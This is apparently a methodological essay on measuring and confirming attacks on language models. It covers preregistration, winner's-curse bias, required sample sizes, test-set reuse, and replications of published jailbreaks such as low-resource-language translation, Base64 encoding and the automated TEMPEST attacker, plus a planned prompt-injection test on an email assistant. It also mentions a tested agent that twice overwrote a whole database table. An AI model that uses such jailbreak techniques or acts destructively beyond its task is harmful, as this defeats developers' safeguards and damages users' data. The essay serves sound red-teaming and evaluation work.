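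Thomas and colleagues closed this loophole by registering a test on a model that did not exist yet. Their plan of 25 March 2026 named four companies and excluded small and special-purpose models, so that an outsider could decide whether any new release qualified. The first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. For someone registering on a random day in the period they studied, the median wait for a qualifying model would have been 10.3 days.

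They also checked whether a determined researcher could get around the rule. A researcher who chose the configuration that was easiest to manipulate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, still failed on the next model at least 60% of the time. But when they built data sets with true differences, a measurement on the next model detected those differences about as often as a second measurement on the original model did.

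This design suits the claim that an attack will work on future models. It is less useful for a claim about one particular model, because if the attack fails on the next release, the original success may have been luck, or the developer may have fixed a real weakness.

Experiments rarely follow the plan exactly, so the team also keeps a log of deviations. Gringras listed nine, including a sixth model added after registration and a different statistical method, and resolved four of them by returning to the original plan. In one case, the items registered as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out to be factual questions about AI. Somebody noticed this before it did any harm, and Gringras registered a new set and kept the old one as a control.

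A useful log entry records the date of the change, the reason for it, what the team already knew about the results, and the results with and without the change. After run 11 of the 20-run study, Moutesidis added a safety instruction to the prompts of both versions of the system, one with a checking stage and one without, because the agent had twice overwritten a whole table in a practice database. The version with the checking stage rejected more findings both before and after the change, so the new instruction can't explain the difference.

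### Attacks that adapt during the test

Some attackers, such as IHO, GPT-Red or a human tester, write new messages for every case. There is no single text to freeze, so the plan has to fix the procedure that produces the texts: the program and the version of the model inside it, its starting instructions, the number of tries, the feedback it receives from the target, and the rule for stopping and choosing a final message. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a method is no longer automatic if researchers adjust the program by hand for each request.

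The program should start each case with an empty memory. If it carries lessons from one case to the next, later cases become easier and the result depends on their order. Carrying lessons over is acceptable if the claim is about an attacker who learns from earlier cases, but then the whole series is one trial, and the team needs several series to measure how much the result varies.

During the test, the program may use one judge to guide its search, but a different judge should decide the final score. The result is a best-of-K rate, so the team should also state in the plan how many times it will re-run each final message.

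A plan can also allow for decisions during the study. Vaccaro's template allows studies in stages if the plan includes the rules for moving from one stage to the next. For example, a team could first try the attacker on 20 spare cases. If it succeeds on fewer than two, the team would give it 50 tries per case in the main test, and otherwise 10. The spare cases would not count towards the result.

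Whether to freeze a text or a procedure depends on the claim being tested. A developer needs a frozen text to test whether a fix stops one particular message, and a frozen procedure to test whether it stops an attacker who keeps trying.

### How many cases the test needs

The size of the test depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance d either side of a success rate p, the number of independent cases is about:

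n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate near 20% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 cases.

| Expected success rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |

A team that wants to show that an attack's success rate is above some level can calculate the required number of successes in advance. For example, if the level is 20% and the team has 250 inboxes, it needs at least 63 successes for the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval to be above 20%. An attack with a true rate of 20% has only a 2.6% chance of reaching 63 successes, while one with a true rate of 30% has a 96% chance. With 37 successes or fewer, the whole interval is below 20%. With 38 to 62, the interval includes 20%, so the test doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below that level.

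Basing these calculations on the success rate from the search is risky because that rate is probably too high. İşcan estimated that the planned tests had a 72% and an 83% chance of confirming two earlier findings if the effects were as large as they had first appeared, but only between a 16% and a 38% chance if the true effects were half that size. The plan therefore included a rule, set in advance, that a weak result in the expected direction would count as a failure to confirm but not as a refutation.

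Comparing two attacks takes fewer cases if both are tried on the same ones, because only the cases where their results differ matter. İşcan compared two ways of getting a model to repair a program, using the same 290 combinations of task and model for both. Starting again from scratch succeeded on 25 where showing the model its faulty code failed, and the reverse happened on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in favour of starting again would occur about 0.1% of the time.

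An attack that never succeeds in a test may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero successes in 300 cases only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. In 60 runs across the two planned studies by Moutesidis, the agent never contacted a decoy machine it was supposed to leave alone, but the true rate of contact could still be as high as 5% per run on the same two practice websites.

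All of this assumes that the cases are independent. If they come in groups of m similar cases, the number of independent cases they are worth is roughly:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 250 inboxes belong to 50 simulated people with five each, and ρ is 0.3, they are worth only about 114 independent inboxes.

Agent benchmarks often create many cases by combining a few tasks with a few goals. Hofer and colleagues' 80 pairs came from 20 user tasks and 16 attacker's goals. An easy task raises the score of every pair it belongs to, and so does an easy goal. Suppose that differences between tasks account for 20% of the total variance in results, differences between goals for 30%, and everything else for 50%. The variance of the average success rate is then the total variance multiplied by:

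0.2/20 + 0.3/16 + 0.5/80 = 0.035

For n independent cases, the multiplier would be 1/n, so the 80 pairs are equivalent to 1/0.035, or about 29, independent cases. At a success rate of 20%, the margin of error is nearly 15 points instead of the 9 that 80 independent cases would give. Running each pair six times gives 480 results but barely reduces the margin, because it adds no new tasks or goals. If the claim is only about those 16 goals, differences between them no longer add uncertainty, but the result can't be generalized to other goals.

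The analysis must also account for responses that share a test item. Gringras had 60,112 responses but only 2,617 different items, because up to six models answered each item in four set-ups. Gringras calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole items, with all their responses, and measuring how much the result varied between samples. Treating the responses as 60,112 independent cases would have made the results seem more precise for new items than they were.

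### Why a test set wears out

A test set is no longer fresh once it has been used. If a team measures 20 attacks on the same 250 cases, and each has a true success rate of 20%, the best will score nearly 25% on average. The bias grows if the team also writes each new attack to suit the cases where earlier ones failed, because it is then using the test set to search for attacks. This can happen on a public benchmark without anyone breaking a rule, as each new team builds on the attacks that did well in earlier papers.

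In a 2015 article in *Science*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" to slow this process down. The researchers never see the test set. They send each candidate to a program that compares its scores on the search set and the test set. If the scores differ by less than a set threshold, the program returns the search score, which the researchers already knew. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers, after which the test set is no longer usable.

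This works best with large test sets, because the noise has to be big enough to hide the influence of any single case. With a few hundred cases, that much noise would blur the differences that most teams want to measure. It is simpler to use the test set once, add it to the search material afterwards, and collect new cases for the next test.

A team can also misuse fresh cases by repeating the test until it passes. The attack with a true rate of 20% had a 2.6% chance of reaching 63 successes out of 250. Over ten tests, each on a new set, its chance of passing at least once would be about 23%. İşcan therefore allowed each discovery only one new planned test and excluded the original data from the new analysis.

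That retest used new random seeds and new responses, but the same 290 combinations of task and model. All three planned comparisons passed, which is evidence that the earlier results were not just lucky runs, but the retest could not show whether they would hold on other tasks. On a separate set of 60 combinations, one of the three comparisons was reversed, though 60 is too few to overturn the main result.

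Registering a plan to use new cases does not ensure that the cases are new. The registered plan for the second phase of *Safety Under Scaffolding* specified items that did not overlap with the main study, but all 600 had already appeared in it. Gringras disclosed this and reported the results as descriptive only. A program that compared the item lists before the first run would have caught the mistake.

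### A completed protocol

The following plan, with invented details, is for the email assistant described at the beginning. The search resembled the earlier example, in which 100 candidates were tested on 20 cases each and luck more than doubled the winner's expected score. The team has since tested five finalists on a validation set and now wants to know whether the winner works on more than a fifth of new inboxes.

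| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chosen message makes the assistant send an unauthorised email from more than 20% of new inboxes, on a single attempt. The claim covers one user task (summarising the two latest emails) and one attacker's goal. |
| Search history | 100 candidates on 20 search inboxes, best score 45% (9 of 20). Five finalists on 100 validation inboxes, best score 31%. |
| Selection rule | Highest validation score; the shorter message wins a tie. |
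| Attack | One fixed message, sent as the latest email. The team registers the hash of the file and keeps the text private until the developer has responded. |
| Target | Assistant version 4.2, with the exact model version on record. The program logs the model name for every response and stops if it changes. |
| Settings | Standard system prompt and tools, temperature 0.7, at most 2,048 tokens per response. |
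| Test cases | 250 inboxes, each from a different simulated person. No person, company or email template appears in the search or validation sets. A colleague outside the search team holds the files. |
| Attempts | One per inbox, in a random order fixed in advance. |
| Judge | A program that checks whether the assistant called its email tool with the specified address and text. A message that a filter blocks counts as a failure. |
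| Checks on the judge | Two people read the logs of all successes and 50 random failures. The program's count remains the main result, and the team reports any disagreements beside it. |
| Control | The same 250 inboxes with a harmless email in place of the attack. |
| Exclusions | None after the assistant has begun to respond. If the service fails before that, one new run; a second failure counts as a failed attack. If this happens in more than 12 inboxes, the test is void. |
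| Main measure | Successes divided by 250, with a 95% confidence interval. |
| Decision | 63 or more successes: confirmed. 38 to 62: not confirmed, question open. 37 or fewer: the rate is below 20%. |
| Secondary measure | Success within ten attempts on each inbox, from nine further runs after the main test. No threshold, and no effect on the decision. |
| Stopping | After all 250 inboxes. Nobody sees the count before then. |
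| Registration | Plan, list of case identifiers and file hashes in a public registry on 10 December 2026. Test on 14 December. |
| Deviations | A dated log, with the reason for each change, what the team knew at the time, and the result with and without the change. |
| Reuse | One test only. The 250 inboxes then join the search material, and any new version of the message needs a new set. |

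## What does replication practice in science teach here?

Psychologists and geneticists have measured how much selected findings shrink when someone tests them on new data, and several fields have tried safeguards against this. Their experience is a useful guide to attack testing where the shrinkage has the same cause, such as searching through many candidates or making a choice after seeing the results. Replications of published attacks are rarer, and some test something narrower than whether the attack works on new cases.

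In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) distinguish reproducing a result (running the same analysis on the same data) from replicating it (testing the claim on new data). A team that reruns a published attack on the original requests and model is mostly checking that the result can be reproduced.

### How much published effects shrink

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The repeats were large enough that about 89 of the 97 significant findings should have been significant again if the original effects had been real and accurately measured, but only 35 were.

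Part of the explanation is a version of the winner's curse that arises when journals favor significant results. Suppose a true effect is as large as one standard error of the study that measures it. Only about 17% of such studies will find a significant effect in the right direction, and the effect they report will be, on average, 2.5 times the true one. If the true effect is three standard errors, 85% of studies will find a significant effect, and they will overstate it by only 9% on average. Favoring significant results therefore exaggerates small effects in small studies the most.

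A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), reported similar results. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to sociology. By the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction, 49% of the papers replicated, even though the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In a smaller project, *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, the replication rate was 28%.

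These percentages depend heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got replication rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the selected original result as evidence of its own replication. A red team would make the same mistake if it averaged an attack's success rates on the search and confirmation cases.

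A single replication may also be inconclusive. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, re-analysed the same project and concluded that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often provide too little information for a firm verdict. Attack tests can have the same problem. If an attack works on 24 of 40 requests and then on 18 of 40 new ones, the drop is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 11.

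### Separate samples in genetics

Geneticists once spent years studying "candidate genes", which they chose because a link to some disease seemed plausible. Nosek and Errington cite a large review that found no support for any of 18 candidate-gene hypotheses about depression, although more than 1,000 articles had studied the genes' effects.

Newer studies search the whole genome and correct for the number of comparisons. They test the equivalent of about a million independent genetic variants, so they divide the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by a million and accept only results below 0.00000005. Researchers then commonly retest the variants that pass this threshold in a separate group of people, which serves the same purpose as the test set in an attack study.

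In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability in quantitative trait genome-wide association studies* (2017), Cameron Palmer and Itsik Pe'er checked whether the winner's curse can explain why some findings fail at this second stage. They shrank the estimated effects from the first stage and calculated how many associations should replicate. In 39 studies with accurate sample sizes and people of similar ancestry in both stages, they predicted that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 did.

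The prediction was worse when the two groups differed in ancestry. The associations that should have replicated most easily did so less often than expected. A variant in these studies is often only a marker that people tend to inherit along with the variant that has the real effect, and that link can be weaker in another population. An attack phrase may likewise work because of a trait that one family of models shares. Shrinkage corrects for luck in the sample, but it doesn't account for differences between populations.

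### Does writing the plan first cause the improvement?

A Registered Report is a journal article that reviewers accept on the basis of its question and methods, before the researchers collect any data. The journal then publishes the results whatever they are. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that 96% of the ordinary articles reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

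The gap is too large to be due to luck, but preregistration is only one possible cause. The guarantee of publication also means that failures get published that would otherwise go unreported. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt. Many of the Registered Reports were replications, and *Psychology, replication & beyond* describes an earlier set of 13 registered replications that failed to confirm 10 of the original results. The editors of that set had asked for important findings whose truth was uncertain, so a high failure rate was likely.

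Preregistration seems to do less without the other features. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but not fewer positive results or smaller effects.

The amount of detail in the plan may matter. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made no visible difference to the signs that researchers had steered their results past the significance threshold. Those signs were weaker when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

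Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers began to register that measure in advance, 2 of 25 did. But other things also changed over those decades, including the standard care that new treatments had to improve on.

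In September 2024, a journal retracted a study that had seemed to show directly that good practice produces findings that replicate. The study reported very high replication rates for 16 new discoveries from four laboratories that used large samples and preregistration. The journal retracted it partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the article said they had (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Retraction Note*).

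None of these comparisons assigned preregistration at random, so nobody knows how much of the improvement preregistration causes by itself. For attack testing, the evidence favours a detailed plan over a bare registration, and gives some reason to commit in advance to publishing failures. A red team could agree with the developer before the test that the team will release the success rate even if the attack fails.

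### Hiding the answer in physics

Physicists sometimes hide the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. An experiment at Fermilab in the United States measured the magnetism of the muon, a particle similar to the electron but heavier, and the result depended on a very precise clock. Two people outside the team shifted the clock's frequency by a secret amount and kept the true value in sealed envelopes. The shift could be up to 25 parts per million, more than 50 times the final uncertainty of the measurement.

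The team could still look for faults in the data and argue about methods, but it couldn't tell which choices would bring the result closer to theory or to an earlier measurement. It opened the envelopes in February 2021, after settling the analysis.

Blinding is most useful for decisions that a written plan did not foresee. In an attack test, a colleague could mix responses to the attack with responses to a harmless control and replace the labels with random codes. The people who look for faulty runs and grade the answers would not then know which responses could raise the success rate. Blinding works badly for attacks that leave traces in the answer, such as a cipher, and it adds little when a program checks whether the agent sent an email.

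### A counterexample from image recognition

Reusing a test set doesn't always lead to serious overfitting. Researchers had compared image-recognition models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

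For each point of accuracy that later models gained on the old images, they gained about 1.1 points on the new images for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If reuse of the old images had caused the drop, the gains on the new images should have been smaller than those on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of that difficulty to how the replication's images were selected. Recht's team had matched new ImageNet images to old ones by how often human workers agreed that a picture showed the object in its label. Only a few workers rated each image, so the scores were noisy. The pool of new images was also worse on average, so a high score was more likely to be due to chance for a new image than for an old one. After correcting for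 this, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Tests of attacks on new requests need a control attack for the same reason.

The reassuring results on test-set reuse may not carry over to attacks. The old image test sets contained at least 10,000 images, and the models learned from separate training images. Many attack searches use fewer than 100 cases and adjust the attack directly to raise its score on them. The preserved rankings are also weak reassurance, because Nguyen and colleagues found that rankings of attacks can reverse when the judge or the number of attempts changes.

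### Thirty rebuilt attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry*, described earlier for its tests on ten models, began by rebuilding 30 published jailbreaks. One AI agent turned each paper into a plan, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original code. The researchers then ran each rebuilt attack with the same requests and target model as the original paper, using the same judge where possible.

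The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with a typical size of about 6. The average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the results are consistent with a true average difference of up to about 3 points in either direction.

This looks far better than psychology's record, but the test was far easier to pass because any fit to the paper's requests, target model or judge would carry over to the rebuilt version. The close match is evidence that the papers describe their attacks well enough to rebuild and that lucky runs did not greatly inflate the published rates, but it doesn't show how the attacks would do on new cases.

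The researchers also used the published rates to guide some of the rebuilding. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its paper's success rate, another coding agent looked for the reason and revised the code once. The researchers kept the revision if it didn't lower the success rate. This happened to six attacks, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these revisions, the overall average would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

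The check caught only rebuilt attacks that fell short of their published rates. Four rebuilt attacks beat their published rates by more than 10 points, which is also a failure to match, but no agent investigated why. One of the four beat its published rate by 20 points, but it had stronger retries than the original, so it was not quite the same attack.

Missing details hindered replication more than chance did. On five attacks, agents that had only the paper's text reached an average attack success rate of 66.5%, while agents that could also read the original code reached 86.3%. The published average was 77.0%. The five included the attacks whose replicated success rates most exceeded the published ones, so having the code may help less in general.

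Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that independent teams could fully reproduce 58% of 64 psychology articles from the final data, but only 28% from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing exclusions and other choices made before the final analysis. In an attack on a language model, the equivalent choices include retries, message formats and response limits.

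The later tests in *Jailbreak Foundry* show that successfully rebuilding an attack reveals little about other models. The attacks below originally targeted GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt, original setting | Rebuilt, on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 94% | 86% | 0% |
| AIM | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| AIR | 95% | 100% | 78% |
| JAIL-CON, version CVT | 79% | 78% | 90% |
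| JAIL-CON, version CIT | 92% | 91% | 94% |

The 30 attacks had an average success rate of 84% in their original settings and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Some of the requests and judges changed along with the model, so the drop isn't due only to the new model. But nobody could have predicted from the original success rates which attacks would still work on GPT-5.1.

### A translation attack that failed a closer reading

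Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. In Scots Gaelic, 43% of the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with less than 1% in English. The rate rose to about 79% when a request counted as a success if it worked in any of several such languages.

Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, tried to repeat the result, starting with the example the original paper had used to illustrate the attack. The original paper had printed only the opening lines of GPT-4's answer. In the replication, GPT-4 began its answer in much the same way, so the replication seemed to have worked, but the rest of the answer was too vague to be useful.

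The attack had reproduced in that GPT-4 again failed to refuse, but the claim that GPT-4 gave harmful help did not hold. One answer can't disprove a rate of 43%, but Bowen and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they are, with 0 for refusals. Many attacks with published success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

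The published rates and the average score are not on the same scale. An average of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the answers were excellent or that all of them were poor, and the published rates often came from other requests and models. The comparison with human graders is more direct because it uses a single scale. On 1,361 responses, a simple search for refusal phrases gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human graders' scores, while StrongREJECT was within about 0.02 of them.

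Bowen and colleagues also found a reason many jailbreaks produce poor answers. They applied the same 37 methods to Dolphin, a model that already complies with harmful requests, and most of the methods made its answers considerably worse. On a general knowledge exam, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% to below 15% when the questions were encoded in Base64. Disguising a request to get it past the safety training can also make it harder for the model to answer well.

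More samples would not have caught this error. If the judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, a confirmation test on thousands of new requests will precisely measure how often the model doesn't refuse, rather than how often the attack succeeds.

### TEMPEST on newer models

TEMPEST is an automated jailbreak in which one language model holds several conversations with the target at once and abandons the least promising. Its developers, Andy Zhou and Ron Arel, reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) used their code to test ten newer models on the same 100 requests.

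The attack had success rates from 96% to 100% on six of the ten models and from 42% to 78% on the other four. Young had proposed that a rate within 5 points of the original would show that the attack still worked, while a drop of more than 10 points would suggest better defences. By that rule the result was mixed, with six models meeting the first criterion and four the second, though Young considers the persistence hypothesis supported.

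The attack wrote new messages for every model, so the study tested the method rather than saved attack texts, but it did not test the method on new requests. Young also replaced the attacking model, GPT-4, with DeepSeek V3.1 and allowed six parallel conversations instead of five. The study included none of the original three targets. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, would have made a good control because anyone can download its weights. A result near 97% on it would have shown that the modified attack was about as strong as the original.

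One comparison does have a control, because the requests and the attack program were the same for both targets. Attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the standard version of Kimi K2 and 42% of the time against a version that reasons at length before answering. The difference probably comes from the target, but with only one such pair, it may not apply to other reasoning models.

The judge is the weakest part of the study. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged whether they had succeeded and was one of the ten targets. On 500 conversations, its labels matched those of a separate safety classifier 78.8% of the time. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, DeepSeek labelled the conversation harmful and the classifier did not, and in the other 32 the reverse was true. If the classifier was right every time, DeepSeek overstated the share of harmful conversations by about 8 percentage points. Young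 accepts that the rates may be slightly too high but is wrong to argue that this strengthens the findings, because the main finding is that the attacks usually work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Repeating an attack takes much less time and money than repeating an experiment on people, so cost is a poor excuse for leaving an attack untested. Young's study took two weeks and about $2,400, while the *Jailbreak Foundry* agents rebuilt an attack in 28 minutes on average. Automated checking is spreading in other fields too. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to check 4,452 published economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

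The harder problem is that the model being studied may no longer exist. Tyner and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the answer depends on what the original claim was about. Testing a claim about GPT-4 as it was in 2023 requires that version. If the company has withdrawn it, a test on a newer model is informative, but it tests a broader claim.

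Publishing an attack can also stop it from working, because the developer may patch the model. A published jailbreak may therefore fail to replicate even if the original result was correct. Genetics doesn't have this problem, since publishing a paper about a variant doesn't change the variant's effect.

The translation attack shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that translating a harmful request no longer works well on its own, while conversations over several turns in Afrikaans succeeded 60% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Human translation raised success in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 30% over machine translation. A low success rate today could therefore reflect better safety training, a bad translation or a stricter judge than the one used in 2023. If the responses from the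 original test were saved, scoring them again with today's judge would at least show whether it is stricter.

Attackers adapt to defences as well, whereas in psychology or genetics nobody is trying to make the effect reappear after a failed replication.

A single case can also prove more in adversarial testing than in psychology. A psychologist usually wants to know the average effect in a population, and one participant who behaves as predicted proves almost nothing about it. But if an agent has sent a user's private files to an attacker even once, and the log is accurate, that version of the agent was vulnerable. Fifty failed attempts to repeat the attack would show that it is unreliable, but the vulnerability would still have been real.

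## When does a security claim need confirmation?

A security claim needs confirmation when it goes beyond the recorded failure. A log of one attack isn't enough to establish how often an agent would fail again, or whether a new defence is good enough to release. Researchers disagree about how much re-testing red teams should do, partly because they have different decisions in mind.

### Three views of red teaming

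Many security researchers treat one verified failure as enough to refute a developer's claim that its safeguards prevent something. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) applies this standard to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The post reports that someone got past the restriction within days. It gives no success rate, and on this view none is needed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism of success rates, calling it a kind of "existence proof" that produces examples of bad behaviour and turns up problems nobody had thought to look for.

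Their criticism applies when somebody compares numbers. The comparison must then meet two conditions, which they call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, three-year survival on one drug is not worth comparing with two-year survival on another, however many patients the trials have. Measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. They recommend that red teams define success, the population of requests and the attacker's resources before measuring anything, and that they report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

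Nasr and colleagues worry instead that tests with fixed attacks make defences look too strong, because a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. When they adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, they got success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Weak test attacks understate the danger, which is the opposite of the winner's curse, and both errors can affect the same published success rate.

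### Fixing a bug

A developer usually needs only one verified failure to decide whether to fix a flaw. Testing the attack on 250 new inboxes first would only leave users exposed for longer. The success rate may help the developer decide which of several flaws to fix first. After making the fix, the developer should test it with new attacks as well as the original text.

People can still disagree about whether a failure happened. A well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots of Fable 5's answers on sensitive topics, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as success before more samples could resolve the dispute.

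People may agree that a model failed and still disagree about what to do. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under a US government directive. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which other widely available models could also do. If so, the jailbreak could have been real without giving attackers any new capability.

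After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that separates these questions. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. A single output can raise the rating if it is serious enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The breadth score most needs a test on fresh cases.

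### Comparing two models

One failure on model A and none on model B does not show that B is safer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often tests of various sizes would detect a real difference. Suppose one model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. With 250 prompts, the size of the smallest of eight public test suites, the chance of detecting the difference is 14.9%. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest, it is 59.3%. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

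These percentages depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. The smallest suite's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test for unnecessary refusals, and the largest suite consists of multiple-choice questions.

Adaptive attacks still require careful measurement. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their success rates to rank the 12 defences, because they tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used. To compare two defences, a team would have to adapt its attacks equally well to both, and equal effort may not achieve that if the team knows one defence better.

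### Declaring a defence adequate

No finite test can rule out every attack. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Kaur agrees that finding no successful attack is not proof of security, but argues that it can be strong evidence and that a developer can calculate how strong before running the test.

The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a high one, pᵤ, and an acceptable one, pₛ. If n independent prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds that the rate is the high one are multiplied by:

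Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the high rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5% and a test of 520 prompts, Λ₀ is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds of the high rate about 14-fold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so the same result lowers those odds by only about 23%.

| High harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts cleanly | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
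|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and a high and a low harm rate seem equally likely beforehand, the odds of the high rate must fall 100-fold before release makes sense. That takes 915 prompts without a harmful response if the high rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

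Kaur also claims that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. For a test of 520 prompts, this is true when the high rate is above about 0.13%, but the claim is easy to misread because both results can support the same conclusion. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the expected number of harmful responses is about five or about three. A single harmful response is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7 compared with 14 for a clean result. All of this assumes that a harm rate of 0.5% is acceptable. If the developer claims that the model never gives a harmful response, one verified failure refutes that claim. Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output at all as a separate question, on which a clean result provides almost no evidence.

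A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompts tested. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary user requests, by two measures of similarity. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

Readers often can't do these calculations because developers leave out the counts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and cases tested. In that result, Claude 2 gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of responses that were harmful is unknown.

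### How to test an attacker that adapts

The same formula works for a whole attack campaign if the two harm rates are replaced by the campaign's chances of success against a vulnerable model and against an acceptable one. In Kaur's invented example, these chances are 90% and 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is vulnerable by nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts if the harm rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign's chance of success against an acceptable model were 85% instead of 10%, even five failures would divide the odds by less than eight.

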